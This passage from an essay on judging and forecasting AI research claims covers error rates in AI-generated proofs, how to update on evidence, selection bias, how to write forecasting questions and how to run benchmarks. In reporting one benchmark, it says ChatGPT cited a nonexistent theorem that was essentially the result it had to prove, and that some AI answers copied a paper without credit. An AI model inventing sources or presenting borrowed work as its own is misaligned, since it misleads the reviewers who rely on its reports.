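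One day is also very little time. By October 10, according to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI had repaired another 14 manuscripts, so 17 of the 722 (about 2.4%) had needed a repair or a withdrawal. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal at the frontier of mathematics. The failure rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Liu reports that OSVerify, a proof-checking agent from Liu's own group, found mistakes that OpenAI's internal model had overlooked in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. The failure rate in that small sample is 100% if any mistake counts, while the rate for the whole release after a day was under 1% if only withdrawals count.

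The three withdrawals all came from a single sign error, so they are closer to one failure than to three. Other papers in the release also depend on each other. One of the most important concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. OpenAI's 62-page proof that no algorithm can relies on two other new results from the same release. If each of those independently has a 90% chance of being right, and the main argument has a 90% chance of being right given that they are, the theorem has only a 73% chance. Because one error can invalidate several papers, a forecaster predicting how many of the 722 will survive should use a wide range.

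Newer models make old rates less useful too. Aletheia ran in December 2025, ten months before the October release, and its 31.5% correctness rate is probably too harsh for a much stronger model. The novelty rate may depend less on the model. Aletheia's problems were mostly obscure, and a forgotten solution to an obscure problem is easy to miss. Specialists are much less likely to have overlooked a solution to a famous conjecture.

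For these reasons, none of the four rates can serve as a base rate for AI claims in general, or even for claims about AI in mathematics.

### A starting figure for a new announcement

Suppose a company announces that its model has proved an open conjecture of moderate importance. The company's own mathematicians have read the proof, but no outsiders have. First Proof suggests a 5/6 chance that the proof is correct. The chance that it addresses the right problem is perhaps 9/10, but this is a guess that close readers would usually notice a mismatch, since no good data exist on how often proofs reviewed this way address the wrong problem. DeepMind's published results suggest a 4/5 chance that the result is new.

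5/6 × 9/10 × 4/5 = 0.6

This figure is rough, because five successes out of six are compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 36% to over 99%, and the novelty rate is also based on only five published results. A forecaster could reasonably start at 0.5 or 0.7 instead, but 0.05 or 0.99 would be hard to justify.

A report still needs the novelty step even when a leading expert has endorsed it. In January 2026 Neel Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Erdős problem 281, and Tao called this "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open problem, as The Decoder reported. Feng and colleagues later listed it among the announced solutions that turned out to be redundant with the literature, although they noted that the AI's proof differed from the old one. Tao was aware of this risk, and when he announced the solution of problem 728 that January, he cautioned that people had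 later found existing solutions in most previous cases.

### A reference class for machine-learning studies

Rates from mathematics aren't useful for judging a study that reports a machine-learning model can predict, say, which patients will fall ill. Such studies often suffer from leakage, meaning the model gets information during training or testing that it wouldn't have in real use. For example, if scans of the same patient end up in both the training data and the test data, the model can score well by recognizing the patient.

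Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan surveyed this problem in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023) and found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They also reexamined studies of civil war in which complex models had seemed to predict conflict far better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Once they corrected the errors, the complex models were hardly better.

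The survey is a strong reason to ask about leakage, but it doesn't provide a rate for discounting reports. Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews that had found leakage, so the survey omits fields where reviewers looked and found none. A forecaster has to judge how likely leakage is in a particular study, and can reasonably raise that estimate if the result beats simple methods by a wide margin and nobody has published the code. Leakage also doesn't always ruin a result. The A-Lab's team dropped one of its 58 targets because it had been in the training data, and most of the other successes remained.

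### Move the forecast

The chance that a report stands, r, is usually not the number a forecaster needs. The question is more often whether something will happen by a deadline, and it can happen even if this report is wrong. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey worked out a rule for updating on uncertain evidence, which in this case gives:

new probability = r + (1 − r)q

Here q is the chance that the event happens by the deadline if the report is wrong. The first term covers the case where the report is right, so the event has already happened. The second covers the case where the report is wrong but somebody may still succeed in time.

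Suppose we want to forecast whether an AI system will produce a new, correct proof of the conjecture by the end of next year. With r = 0.6 from the last example and q = 0.35, the forecast is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.74. Someone who fully believed the announcement would put it near 100%, and someone who ignored it would stay near 35%. Whether to act on a forecast of 74% also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

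Disagreements about r matter a little less than they seem. With q at 0.35, changing r by 10 points moves the forecast by only 6.5 points. If q is 0.9 because nearly everyone expects the event anyway, even a complete withdrawal of the report lowers the forecast by only a few points.

The forecast from the day before the announcement is often a good approximation of q, but q should be higher if the proof fails because of a gap that looks repairable, since the company may fix it within weeks. The formula assumes that a report that stands settles the question. If the question also requires publication in a journal by the deadline, the first r has to be multiplied by the chance of that happening, and q will probably have to come down.

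### Rerun it when a check comes in

An outside mathematician now reads the proof and reports an error. That makes a flaw much more likely but doesn't establish one, because reviewers make mistakes too. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes an apparent error in one of OpenAI's ten results of August 2026. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had lost a bar over a symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. The reviewers withdrew their objection because it was sound only for the altered formula, which wasn't in the paper.

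Suppose a reviewer like this one reports an error in 10% of correct proofs and 50% of flawed ones. At a rate of 5/6, 100 out of 120 proofs are correct and 20 are flawed. The reviewer will report errors in 10 of each, so a proof with a reported error has an even chance of being correct. That lowers r to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36 and the forecast to 58%. If the reviewer finds no error, 90 of the remaining 100 proofs are correct, so r rises to 0.65 and the forecast to 77%.

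| What has happened | Correct | Intended | New | r | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement only | 0.83 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 74% |
| A reviewer finds no error | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 77% |
| A reviewer reports an error | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 58% |
| The company agrees and withdraws the proof | 0 | – | – | 0 | 35% |
| Lean accepts a formal proof | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 82% |
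| Lean accepts it, and specialists confirm that the statement is the intended one | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 87% |

A clean review moves the forecast by only three points, because this reviewer misses half of the flawed proofs. A machine check moves it more. Even with both checks, the last row still has a one-in-five chance that the theorem was already known, which only a literature search can reduce.

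The reviewer's finding also has to match the step. In the August audit, one of two reviewers recommended major revision of a proof about volumes because a passage was too compressed to follow. That complaint is not a report of an error, and Sienicki and Sienicki classify the case as "verification incomplete". A finding like this should leave r roughly where it was.

A theorem can also gain support without anyone rereading the original proof. Another August result showed that a problem about finding the nearest point in a grid is hard to solve even approximately, and a mathematician named Song later proved a much stronger version. If the two use the same definitions and assumptions, the stronger theorem implies the weaker one, so a forecaster can be more confident that the original theorem is true. Song's result is weaker evidence that OpenAI's proof is valid.

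The forecast before the review is the average of the two possible forecasts after it, weighted by their chances. The reviewer would report an error in 20 of the 120 proofs, so an error report has a one-in-six chance. One-sixth of 58% plus five-sixths of 77% is the original 74%. This must hold for any consistent set of forecasts, so a forecaster who expects a forecast to come down after the checks should lower it now.

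### The attempts nobody reports

Public reports overstate how often AI succeeds because failures seldom become public. Tao (2026) called this one of the biggest statistical biases in judging the tools. Individuals and companies have little incentive to announce that a model made no progress on an open problem, and such posts are less likely to spread. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Tao described the results as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". He praised Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven for recording both successes and failures in their database of AI attempts on Erdős problems.

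Leaving out failures distorts costs as well as success rates. OpenAI said each of its ten August results cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) noted that it hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. If there were 90, the real cost per solution was closer to $20,000. OpenAI disclosed more in October, when it said the model had tried about 4,000 problems. Leech and colleagues report that the company claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, which is roughly 6% of the problems the model tried.

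Until someone has checked a proof, unreported failures affect how likely it is to be valid, although they can't make a valid proof wrong. Suppose a tool produces a wrong but convincing proof for 2% of the problems people give it, however hard they are. If it also solves 10% of a set of easy problems, 1,000 attempts will yield 100 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so 83% of the announcements will be right. If it solves 1% of a harder set, there will be 10 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so only a third of the announcements will be right. If it solves only one problem in 1,000, about 5% will be right.

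If two claims have been checked in the same way, the more ambitious one deserves a larger discount. But companies tend to check their most ambitious claims more carefully, as OpenAI did with the unit distance proof, so an ambitious claim can deserve a smaller discount than a modest one. Once a computer has verified a proof, the number of unreported failures doesn't affect whether the proof is correct, though it still matters for predicting how the model will do on the next problem.

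### The winner's curse

Test scores have a related problem called the winner's curse, a name that comes from auctions. When several companies bid on an oil field, the winner is likely to be the one that most overestimated its value. Similarly, a developer who tries many settings and publishes the best score will tend to publish one that was partly lucky.

Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a harness, each with a true score of 50%. If chance moves each measured score by about three points, the best of the 20 will score almost 56% on average, even though nobody has cheated. Someone else who runs the winning version again should expect about 50%.

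Some versions usually really are better than others, so a forecaster should discount only part of the chosen version's lead over the average. If the true differences between versions are about as large as the effects of chance, half of the lead should disappear on a rerun, so a version that scored eight points above the average would be expected to keep about four. A forecaster who doesn't know how many versions the developer tried can ask for a fresh run of the chosen one, which removes the problem as long as the developer publishes the result whatever it is.

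Choosing among proofs is different, because a proof picked from several attempts doesn't get worse when another person reads it. For some First Proof problems, OpenAI's staff used their judgment to pick the best of a few attempts. Such selection improves the answers only as far as the person choosing can check the proofs, because someone who can't spot a subtle error may pick the proof where it is hardest to see.

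### News or noise

Economists have a way to test whether readers should adjust a first estimate before any revision arrives. In *News or Noise?* (1986), Mankiw and Shapiro studied early estimates of US gross national product and found large revisions. When the first estimate showed no change in a quarter, readers could be only 80% confident that the final figure would fall between −2.8% and +2.8% at an annual rate.

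Large revisions could arise in two ways. The first estimate might be the best possible summary of the data available at the time, in which case revisions reflect only new information, or "news". Or it might contain measurement error, or "noise", that later data remove. The difference shows up in whether anyone could have predicted the revisions. A simple test fits this equation to many past estimates:

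revision = a + b × first estimate + error

If revisions are news, a and b should both be zero. If they are noise, b will tend to be negative, because unusually high first estimates are partly high by chance and later come down. *News or Noise?* reports that nobody could have forecast the revisions, so the first estimates used the available information efficiently. Although those estimates were often far off, a forecaster had no reason to adjust them.

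The same distinction is useful for AI reports. A pattern in the revisions suggests that readers should have adjusted for it, but a large revision alone doesn't show that the first report was careless. OpenAI's First Proof revision looks like news, since the first report's wording had allowed for about one failure. DeepMind's repeated cuts to its count of new results look more like a predictable error, since they all came from finding earlier work in the literature. Feng and colleagues called their classification an upper bound on novelty, so readers should have expected the true number of new results to be lower.

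Nobody can yet run the test properly on AI reports, because it needs a large collection of first and later versions of reports. Croushore and Stark (2001), in *A real-time data set for macroeconomists*, built one for economics by saving the major US statistics as they stood in each quarter. They also gave an example of how data revisions can affect forecasts. OpenAI's history file for the October manuscripts is a small step in this direction, but companies often edit a launch post without keeping the old figures. The cases in the earlier sections can't replace such a collection, since many became well known because of their revisions.

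The comparison with economics fails in other ways too. A statistics agency publishes every quarter, whether the economy grew or shrank, while a company announces its successes and can leave its other results unreported, so first reports could be too optimistic even if every announcer described its own result honestly. The agency also measures roughly the same thing each time, while AI reports concern different tasks, and the models change so quickly that the pattern from one year may not hold in the next. And the figure for economic growth is eventually fairly settled, whereas some questions about AI, such as how much of a cyberattack the model carried out by itself, may never be settled unless the company releases its logs.

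Forecasters can still test their own discounts in much the same way. They can save a copy of each report on the day it appears, write down r and the reading it applies to, and record the outcome later. Of 20 reports they gave a 60% chance of standing, about 12 should stand. If only six do, the discount was almost certainly too small, unless several of the failures came from the same mistake.

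## Write forecasting questions that survive later corrections

Forecasters can learn from their records only if someone can determine each question's answer. Revisions make that harder because the answer may change after people have received their scores or winnings. A question's wording matters just as much. In July 2025, AI models reached the gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and several questions that seemed to be about this event had different answers.

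### One gold medal, different answers

The IMO gives high school students six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. In 2025, a gold medal required 35 of 42 points. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that a model from each company scored exactly 35 by solving the first five problems. IMO graders marked the answers from Google's model, while OpenAI had three former medalists mark the answers from its model.

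Three years earlier, the AI researcher Paul Christiano had bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, on whether an AI built before one of the International Math Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 would be able to win gold. Christiano gave this a probability of less than 8%, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16% (Christiano, 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*). Manifold, a site where people bet mostly with play money, ran a market on the same event, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. It would resolve yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. The price was 45% about a week before OpenAI's announcement, and the market later resolved yes with Christiano's confirmation.

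Other questions had stricter rules.

| Question | What a yes required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, any AI | Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledges the success | Yes |
| Manifold, public AI only | Outsiders had access to the model before the contest | No |
| Polymarket | One of two prize projects shows that an AI has won | Last listed trades at 99.9 cents for No |

The Polymarket terms come from Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*. One of its two sources was the IMO Grand Challenge, which required developers to release their AI publicly before the contest began, but Google and OpenAI had used unreleased models. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year* relied on similar sources. Before the contest, a trader commenting on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* noticed that real-money markets stood at about 30% while Manifold was at 70%. Another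 trader guessed that the lower-priced markets were about open-source AI. Averaging the two prices would have mixed forecasts of different events.

### The task, and what counts as new

A strict definition of the task lets everyone forecast the same thing, but it can stray further from what people care about than a loose definition, which may leave room for disagreement even when it uses everyday words. Alexander's *Mantic Monday* describes how Polymarket traders bet over $100 million on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit, then could not agree on whether his jacket counted as a suit.

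The same problem arose in 2023, when a forecaster scored a 2016 survey that had asked AI experts when machines would reach various milestones. One was beating "the best" StarCraft II players. The forecaster first counted this as achieved, because AlphaStar had beaten professionals, but reversed the verdict when a reader argued that "the best" meant the very top players. A milestone about explaining moves in a game changed from not achieved to achieved. The forecaster also left out writing a good high school essay, judging that Bing's chatbot had arrived too late for the February 2023 cutoff. Including it would have raised the experts' Brier score, a measure of error, from 0.21 to 0.24. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, so the experts' lead over that baseline would have shrunk from 0.04 to 0.01.

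Strict criteria can also become outdated. A Metaculus question from 2020 asks when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear. To qualify, a single system must pass a kind of Turing test associated with the Loebner Prize, a test of ambiguous pronouns, and the mathematics section of the SAT, and it must learn to explore Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play. Its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams. These were reasonable signs of general ability in 2020, but the Loebner Prize no longer runs, and models that learn from most of the public web have probably seen more than ten SAT exams. The title is still about general intelligence, but the answer could depend on an old video game and the contents of a training set. People who cite the forecast should therefore quote the criteria with it.

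A question about a narrow task can also resolve cleanly and reveal little. Christiano mainly doubted that AI could solve the hardest IMO problems, and he gave only a 4% chance to an AI solving one. Neither company's model solved problem 6, the hardest in 2025. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do, so the medal was weak evidence of progress. A second question about problem 6 would have covered more of the disagreement.

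Novelty needs its own rule. For a theorem, a website's "open" label is easy to check, but only a rule against earlier published proofs would have excluded the results of GPT-5's literature search. For a test, novelty means that the model hasn't seen the problems. Early in 2025, traders on Manifold argued over whether a new model could meet the market's criteria by solving the 2024 problems, which had been online for months. Christiano ruled that only the 2025 contest would count. *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (qumeric, 2022), a question about the informatics olympiad, resolved to February 3, 2025, although that contest takes place in summer.

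### Human help and test conditions

A workable rule on human help lists what people may do. Almost nothing would satisfy a question that allows no help, since somebody has to choose the problem and start the program, but a question that allows any help could resolve yes because a mathematician used a chatbot to tidy up a proof. Christiano, for example, let people translate the IMO problems into a formal language, provided that the translation wouldn't give a human contestant any meaningful assistance.

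Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) had no such list. After it resolved no on July 29, a trader objected that researchers had just obtained strong results from a public model with clever prompting. The market's creator replied that the researchers had given the model hints and sampled one solution 20 times. The reply was reasonable, since people who know the answers can nudge a model toward them without meaning to, but the rules hadn't mentioned hints or repeated attempts.

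Christiano's rules for the bet covered repeated attempts. A company could not make a hundred attempts of four and a half hours each and report the one that won gold, but it could split its computers among a hundred approaches during a single session if the system chose the final answer by itself. The limit on repeated attempts matters less for formal proofs, because a computer can reject the invalid ones. Written solutions need human graders, and as one Manifold trader put it, nobody will read and grade ten of them.

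A question with more conditions depends on more facts that companies may not disclose, so it needs a default for missing information. Christiano, for example, planned to assume that a system had gone over the limit if its developer didn't reveal the running time and the system seemed to benefit from a lot of computing. A question about a benchmark should name the harness and the budget, because one model can have several valid scores.

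### Sources and their ranking

A short list of acceptable sources prevents arguments about whom to believe, but the question can't be resolved if those sources don't publish the necessary data. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues had AI agents write 1,499 questions, and an expert carefully resolved 100 of them. Three had no valid answer because the required data weren't available, and for two of those, the permitted sources had never published such data. Before opening a question, its writer should look up last year's answer in the named source.

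Journalists can all repeat the same mistake, so ranking the sources is better than accepting any "credible reports". For a theorem, a machine check and named outside specialists should rank above the company's paper, and the paper above news reports. Question writers should also specify what happens if a source disappears. Metaculus tries to replace a defunct source with an equivalent one unless the question's rules prohibit it.

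Even an excellent source shouldn't be the only basis for resolving a question. Polymarket once asked whether Russia would capture a Ukrainian town, and said it would use maps from the Institute for the Study of War to resolve the question. Hours before the deadline, the map showed the town as captured. Polymarket resolved the question yes, the supposed Russian advance disappeared from the map, and the institute called the edit that had shown it "unapproved", according to Alexander. Requiring the map to stay the same for three days would have prevented this.

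### Dates, waiting periods and vintages

An AI system can do something weeks or months before the public hears about it. Aletheia's new Erdős results date from December 2025 but became public only in late January. A question with a December 31 deadline would have resolved yes if the event date counted and no if the announcement date did.

Using the event date is closer to what most people mean, but it relies on the developer's records and leaves the question unsettled after the deadline. *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* quotes a Metaculus question that used the date of the test. Using the announcement date is simpler, but a company can then decide the outcome by publishing a week earlier or later. A compromise is to use the event date but require publication soon afterward. One of the IMO markets on Manifold allowed a month.

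A forecasting question needs an exact deadline. The creator of Manifold's main IMO market changed its title from "by 2025" to "by the end of 2025". Christiano said the biggest confusion was whether the AI had to exist before the July contest or could attempt the problems until December. He had meant before the contest, which he gave 8%, and would have given the December deadline about 10%.

A waiting period gives people time to check a report before the question resolves. The earlier cases suggest that a few months would be enough to catch many errors in mathematics. People found an old solution to one Erdős problem within hours, and OpenAI gave up on one of its First Proof answers after six days. But the correction to the A-Lab paper took more than two years. The Clay Mathematics Institute also waits at least two years after publication before it awards its prizes, so a question that required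 a Clay prize by the end of 2027 would resolve no even if an AI published a correct proof tomorrow.

When a question takes a long time to settle, forecasters learn more slowly from their mistakes, and traders can't use their money for anything else. Someone who could earn 4% a year elsewhere should pay only about 98 cents for a share that is certain to pay a dollar in six months. In a market that takes years to settle, the price can be well below the true probability for this reason alone.

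The question writer must also specify which version of a figure counts. Kalshi asked how many people had watched the 2025 Oscars and planned to settle when a major news source published a figure. The New York Times published one within minutes, without calling it preliminary, and a higher one the next day. Kalshi kept the first figure, which was a fair reading of its rules but rewarded people who had predicted the wrong audience size. Asking for "the latest figure that the source has published by noon on March 10" would have avoided the dispute. The first figure is the right choice only if the forecast is about the announcement itself, such as how a company's share price will react to it.

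### Who decides, and when they may reopen a question

On Kalshi, a staff member decides whether an event meets the criteria. Polymarket holds a vote among owners of a cryptocurrency, who lose money if they vote with the minority. They have a reason to vote for the truth if they expect others to do so, but the system can go wrong. Alexander describes a March 2025 vote on whether Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal, in which traders holding yes shares pushed for a yes while Polymarket's staff were away. An employee recommended no with two minutes left, saw that it was too late to change the result, and switched to yes.

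People with a stake in a forecast shouldn't judge whether it came true, as the blogger Scott Alexander found after betting on AI image generation in 2022. According to a summary by Surge AI, a company that grades AI output, he would win $3,000 if a model accurately drew at least three of five odd scenes by June 1, 2025, with ten tries at each. One scene was a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander (2022) declared victory that September using images from Google's Imagen. Readers objected, Surge AI's graders agreed with them, and he withdrew the claim.

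Surge AI's *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* later found that two newer models also fell short. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether a model would satisfy Surge AI's Edwin Chen by the end of 2023. The community forecast stood at 90%, but the question resolved no. Forecasters had to predict Chen's standards as well as image quality, and may have misjudged his standards.

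*Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* describes an unofficial test before the deadline, in which a newer Google model managed four of the five pictures. Alexander reports in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that Gwern, the writer named as judge in the original terms, ruled in his favor after the deadline. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted this but denied that AI had mastered the general skill of combining parts into a whole, which a ruling on five pictures could not settle.

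A resolution council is one or more people named in advance to decide how a question resolves. Metaculus uses councils for questions that might be among the top 1% in importance. A council can handle cases that the question's writer didn't foresee, and it can judge what is feasible. For example, the experts surveyed in 2016 gave a 90% chance that AI would by now be able to beat people at Angry Birds, but apparently no major lab has seriously tried. A council could judge whether a competent lab would succeed. But forecasters then have to predict the council's opinion, so the written rules should settle as much as possible.

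AI judges are cheap and seem accurate enough for routine questions. Bosse and colleagues estimate that their system gets about 5% of questions wrong and that a person needs 13 minutes per question. But the system's three main agents, all running on Gemini 3 Pro, answered too readily. On their own, they would not have rejected any question as unanswerable.

Metaculus doesn't score questions it can't settle. It calls a question ambiguous if the facts are unclear, as might happen with a question about whether AI did 80% of the work in the 2025 espionage campaign, because outsiders can't read the logs. Metaculus annuls a question if the facts are clear but the criteria don't cover them, as could happen if a question didn't say whether finding an old proof counts as solving a problem. Bosse and colleagues put the historical annulment rate on Metaculus at about 8%.

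Re-resolution means changing the recorded outcome after a question has been settled. Metaculus may do this if the outcome was wrong given the information available at the time. Question writers can also state from the start that they will use early results and change the outcome if the final ones differ, which gives forecasters quick feedback. A strict ban on changes makes scores final but leaves known errors in the record. If any new evidence can reopen a question, scores can always change. A sensible compromise is to correct the judge's mistakes for a limited time and leave later discoveries to a separate question.

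A site that only keeps scores can recalculate them, but a real-money market may have paid people who have already withdrawn the cash. The market can still publish the corrected outcome beside the one it paid on, so that anyone studying its accuracy uses the right one. It can also compensate the losers from its own funds, or hold back part of each payment until a fixed date. The creator of Manifold's question about public models made an unusual promise to compensate people who had bet on yes. If someone found a prompting method that won gold on the 2025 problems with one of the existing public models, and the same method came close to gold in 2026, they would get twice what they would have won.

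### A question rewritten

Suppose someone proposes the question "Will an AI solve a famous open problem by 2027?" By most readings, AI had already done so in 2026, with the unit distance and Navier–Stokes problems. The question also leaves unclear whether "by 2027" includes 2027. Three possible revisions reveal further problems.

- The gap: On November 20, 2027, a company publishes an AI proof of a famous conjecture. Outsiders find a gap in December. The company fills it with a new argument on January 25, 2028, and Lean accepts the result in March.
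- The hidden lemma: In September 2027 a company publishes a correct proof and says its AI worked alone. In February 2028 the logs show that an employee had supplied the main idea.
- The rival: An AI system starts work on June 1, 2027, and its developer publishes a correct proof on June 10. Another team had published its own proof on June 9.

The original wording doesn't settle any of these cases. A better draft might be: "Will an AI system prove or disprove the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture or P = NP before January 1, 2028, according to two major news organizations?" This specifies the problems and the deadline. But in the case of the gap, the question would now resolve yes in November because of a proof that didn't work, and the other two cases would still be open to argument.

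The final version keeps the three problems and the deadline, and replaces the news organizations with these rules:

1. The proof must settle one of the three statements as the Clay Institute's official description words it on the day the question opens. Special cases don't count.
2. No other complete proof was public when the AI's successful run began, and the records show no sign that the AI read one later. If the developer can't document the starting date, the publication date replaces it.
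3. People may choose the problem, supply published papers and general advice, select among results and edit the wording. They may not contribute an unpublished idea about the problem or repair a step. The developer must show the council its records, or the proof doesn't count.
4. Computing power, running time, software and the number of attempts are unlimited.
5. Either Lean accepts the proof and two outside specialists confirm the formal statement, or three outside specialists confirm in writing that they have read the whole proof and found it correct. News stories and the developer's own statements are not enough.
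6. The complete proof must be public before the deadline. Later versions may correct only misprints and wording.
7. The council rules six months after a proof appears, using the evidence it has that day. If nobody has confirmed the proof by then, it doesn't count. The question resolves yes as soon as one proof qualifies, and no once the deadline has passed and no proof is still waiting for a ruling.
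8. The council consists of three mathematicians, named at the start, who have no financial ties to AI companies and no bets on the question. The majority decides.
9. For three months after a ruling, the council may correct a mistake about evidence it already had. Later discoveries don't change the outcome.

| What happens | Original wording | Second draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap | Arguable | Yes | No |
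| The hidden lemma | Arguable | Arguable | No |
| The rival | Arguable | Arguable | Yes |

The result in the gap case will annoy some people, since an AI did prove the conjecture, less than a month late. A looser rule could allow repairs after the deadline, but the council would then have to decide when a repair becomes a new proof. It's simpler to ask the same question again with a deadline at the end of 2028. In the rival case, the outcome now depends on a date in the developer's records. If the other team had published in May, the answer would be no, even if the AI had found its proof independently.

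The council may still have to judge whether a piece of advice was general or contained an idea about the problem, but it can at least consult the records.

### Will the first report still stand?

The final version does not distinguish a flawless announcement from a badly exaggerated one if both lead to a yes. A companion question can measure the difference: "If a developer announces before January 1, 2028 that its AI has settled one of these three problems, will the first such announcement still stand twelve months later?"

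On the day of the announcement, the council saves a copy and lists the announcement's claims about correctness, the exact statement, novelty and human help. A year later, the council checks each claim. The question resolves yes if the developer hasn't withdrawn or narrowed any of them and the council finds none of them false. Corrected misprints and upward revisions don't affect the resolution. If nobody makes an announcement, the question is annulled.

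This question would resolve no in both the gap case and the hidden lemma case. In the rival case, the answer would depend on the developer's wording. The claim "our system has proved the conjecture" would stand, but "our system is the first to prove the conjecture" would not. The main question would resolve yes with either wording.

Forecasters might reasonably give the main question 30% and the companion 50%. They would then be saying that a qualifying proof is unlikely by the deadline, and that the first announcement, if one comes, has an even chance of needing a correction. If writers attached a companion like this to every major AI question, the results would eventually show how often first reports hold up, replacing the previous section's guess based on a handful of cases.

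## Publish evaluation results that will not need rewriting

People who announce an AI result usually already know how many attempts failed, who helped and what the run cost. Many results are revised because that information comes out later. Researchers can prevent most of these revisions by setting the rules before a test and publishing everything that follows, including the failures. Two mathematics benchmarks from 2026 did this unusually well, though both still needed footnotes.

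### First Proof, second batch

First Proof, a test built on mathematicians' unpublished problems, was open to anyone in February. *First Proof Second Batch* describes the next ten problems, for which the organizers handled nearly every step themselves.

| | February 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the systems | Participants | The organizers |
| Models allowed | Any, including unreleased ones | Only models open to the public by May 28 |
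| Human help | Nobody verified it | None once a run had started |
| Grading | Informal online discussion | Two or three specialists per answer, who didn't know which system wrote it |

Each team handed over code that called public models. The organizers ran it on a server they controlled, gave it all ten problems and collected whatever it had written within 24 hours. They replaced the systems' names with animal names such as Ocelot and Badger. Thirty mathematicians then refereed the answers, rating each one as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or a reject. The first two ratings counted as passes. Most arguments would be about the line between minor and major revisions, so the organizers told referees to call a revision minor if they were confident that a mathematician in the field could fix the error without anyone having to review the fix.

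Contributors also wrote down in advance how new and difficult they thought their solutions were, which made it harder to call a problem easy after an AI had solved it. In April the organizers tried the candidate problems on several models, under an arrangement that kept the providers from storing the questions. The organizers dropped two candidates because the answers followed quickly from existing papers.

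### Seven out of ten, or 17 out of 39

Four systems took part: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses from academic teams. They produced 39 answers, and at least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. The editors' verdicts give these totals for each system:

| System | Main model | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
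| Moonshot (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |

Of the 39 answers, 17 (44%) passed. "Seven out of ten" describes the four systems combined, and no single system did that well. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gave the best system six or seven and ChatGPT four or five, because some answers were borderline. The organizers published the answers and the referees' reports, so readers can see where these figures come from.

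UCLA's harness cost 41 times as much as ChatGPT and passed the same five problems. ProofCouncil, by contrast, improved on the model it was built around. It passed six of the nine problems it finished, while ChatGPT passed four of those nine. ProofCouncil has no answer to problem 6 because errors from OpenAI's servers used up its time. The organizers thought it would plausibly have passed, but they left the entry blank. ChatGPT's passing answer to that problem came from a separate retry. A critic could fairly ask why only one system got a second chance, but the paper discloses both the server errors and the retry.

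A pass also means less than some readers might assume. Problem 3 is to find the probabilities for which a certain inequality holds. ProofCouncil settled only some cases, but so did the mathematicians who set the problem. Referees could also pass a correct proof with terrible citations. Some answers to problem 2 closely followed a published paper, down to its labels, without crediting it. The organizers listed citation faults separately, so a later complaint about plagiarism wouldn't change the number of correct proofs.

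Specialist referees were especially useful on problem 4, where every system failed. ChatGPT's answer relied on a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. The paper contains no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the statement ChatGPT was supposed to prove.

### What the rules cost

The organizers announced the second batch on March 14 and published the results on June 10. They needed thirty specialists to grade 39 answers and would need specialists again for every new model. Computing for the four systems cost about $9,100, including $951 for ProofCouncil's failed answer to problem 4.

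The biggest drawback was the loss of access to the strongest models. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, told Howlett that a public service had to test models the public could use. But eight days before the cutoff for public models, OpenAI had announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. No other AI company entered. The June results are therefore a good measure of what a mathematician could buy that month, but they probably understate what the labs' best systems could do.

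### FrontierMath Erdős

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős, the benchmark of 68 hard open problems, can test unreleased models and doesn't need referees to check each answer. Adamczewski and Bloom designed it in response to a lecture in which Terence Tao said that companies reporting AI mathematics results seldom disclosed their failures, their costs, the amount of human guidance or the overlap with existing literature. Adamczewski and Bloom added that nobody was systematically comparing models on the same problems.

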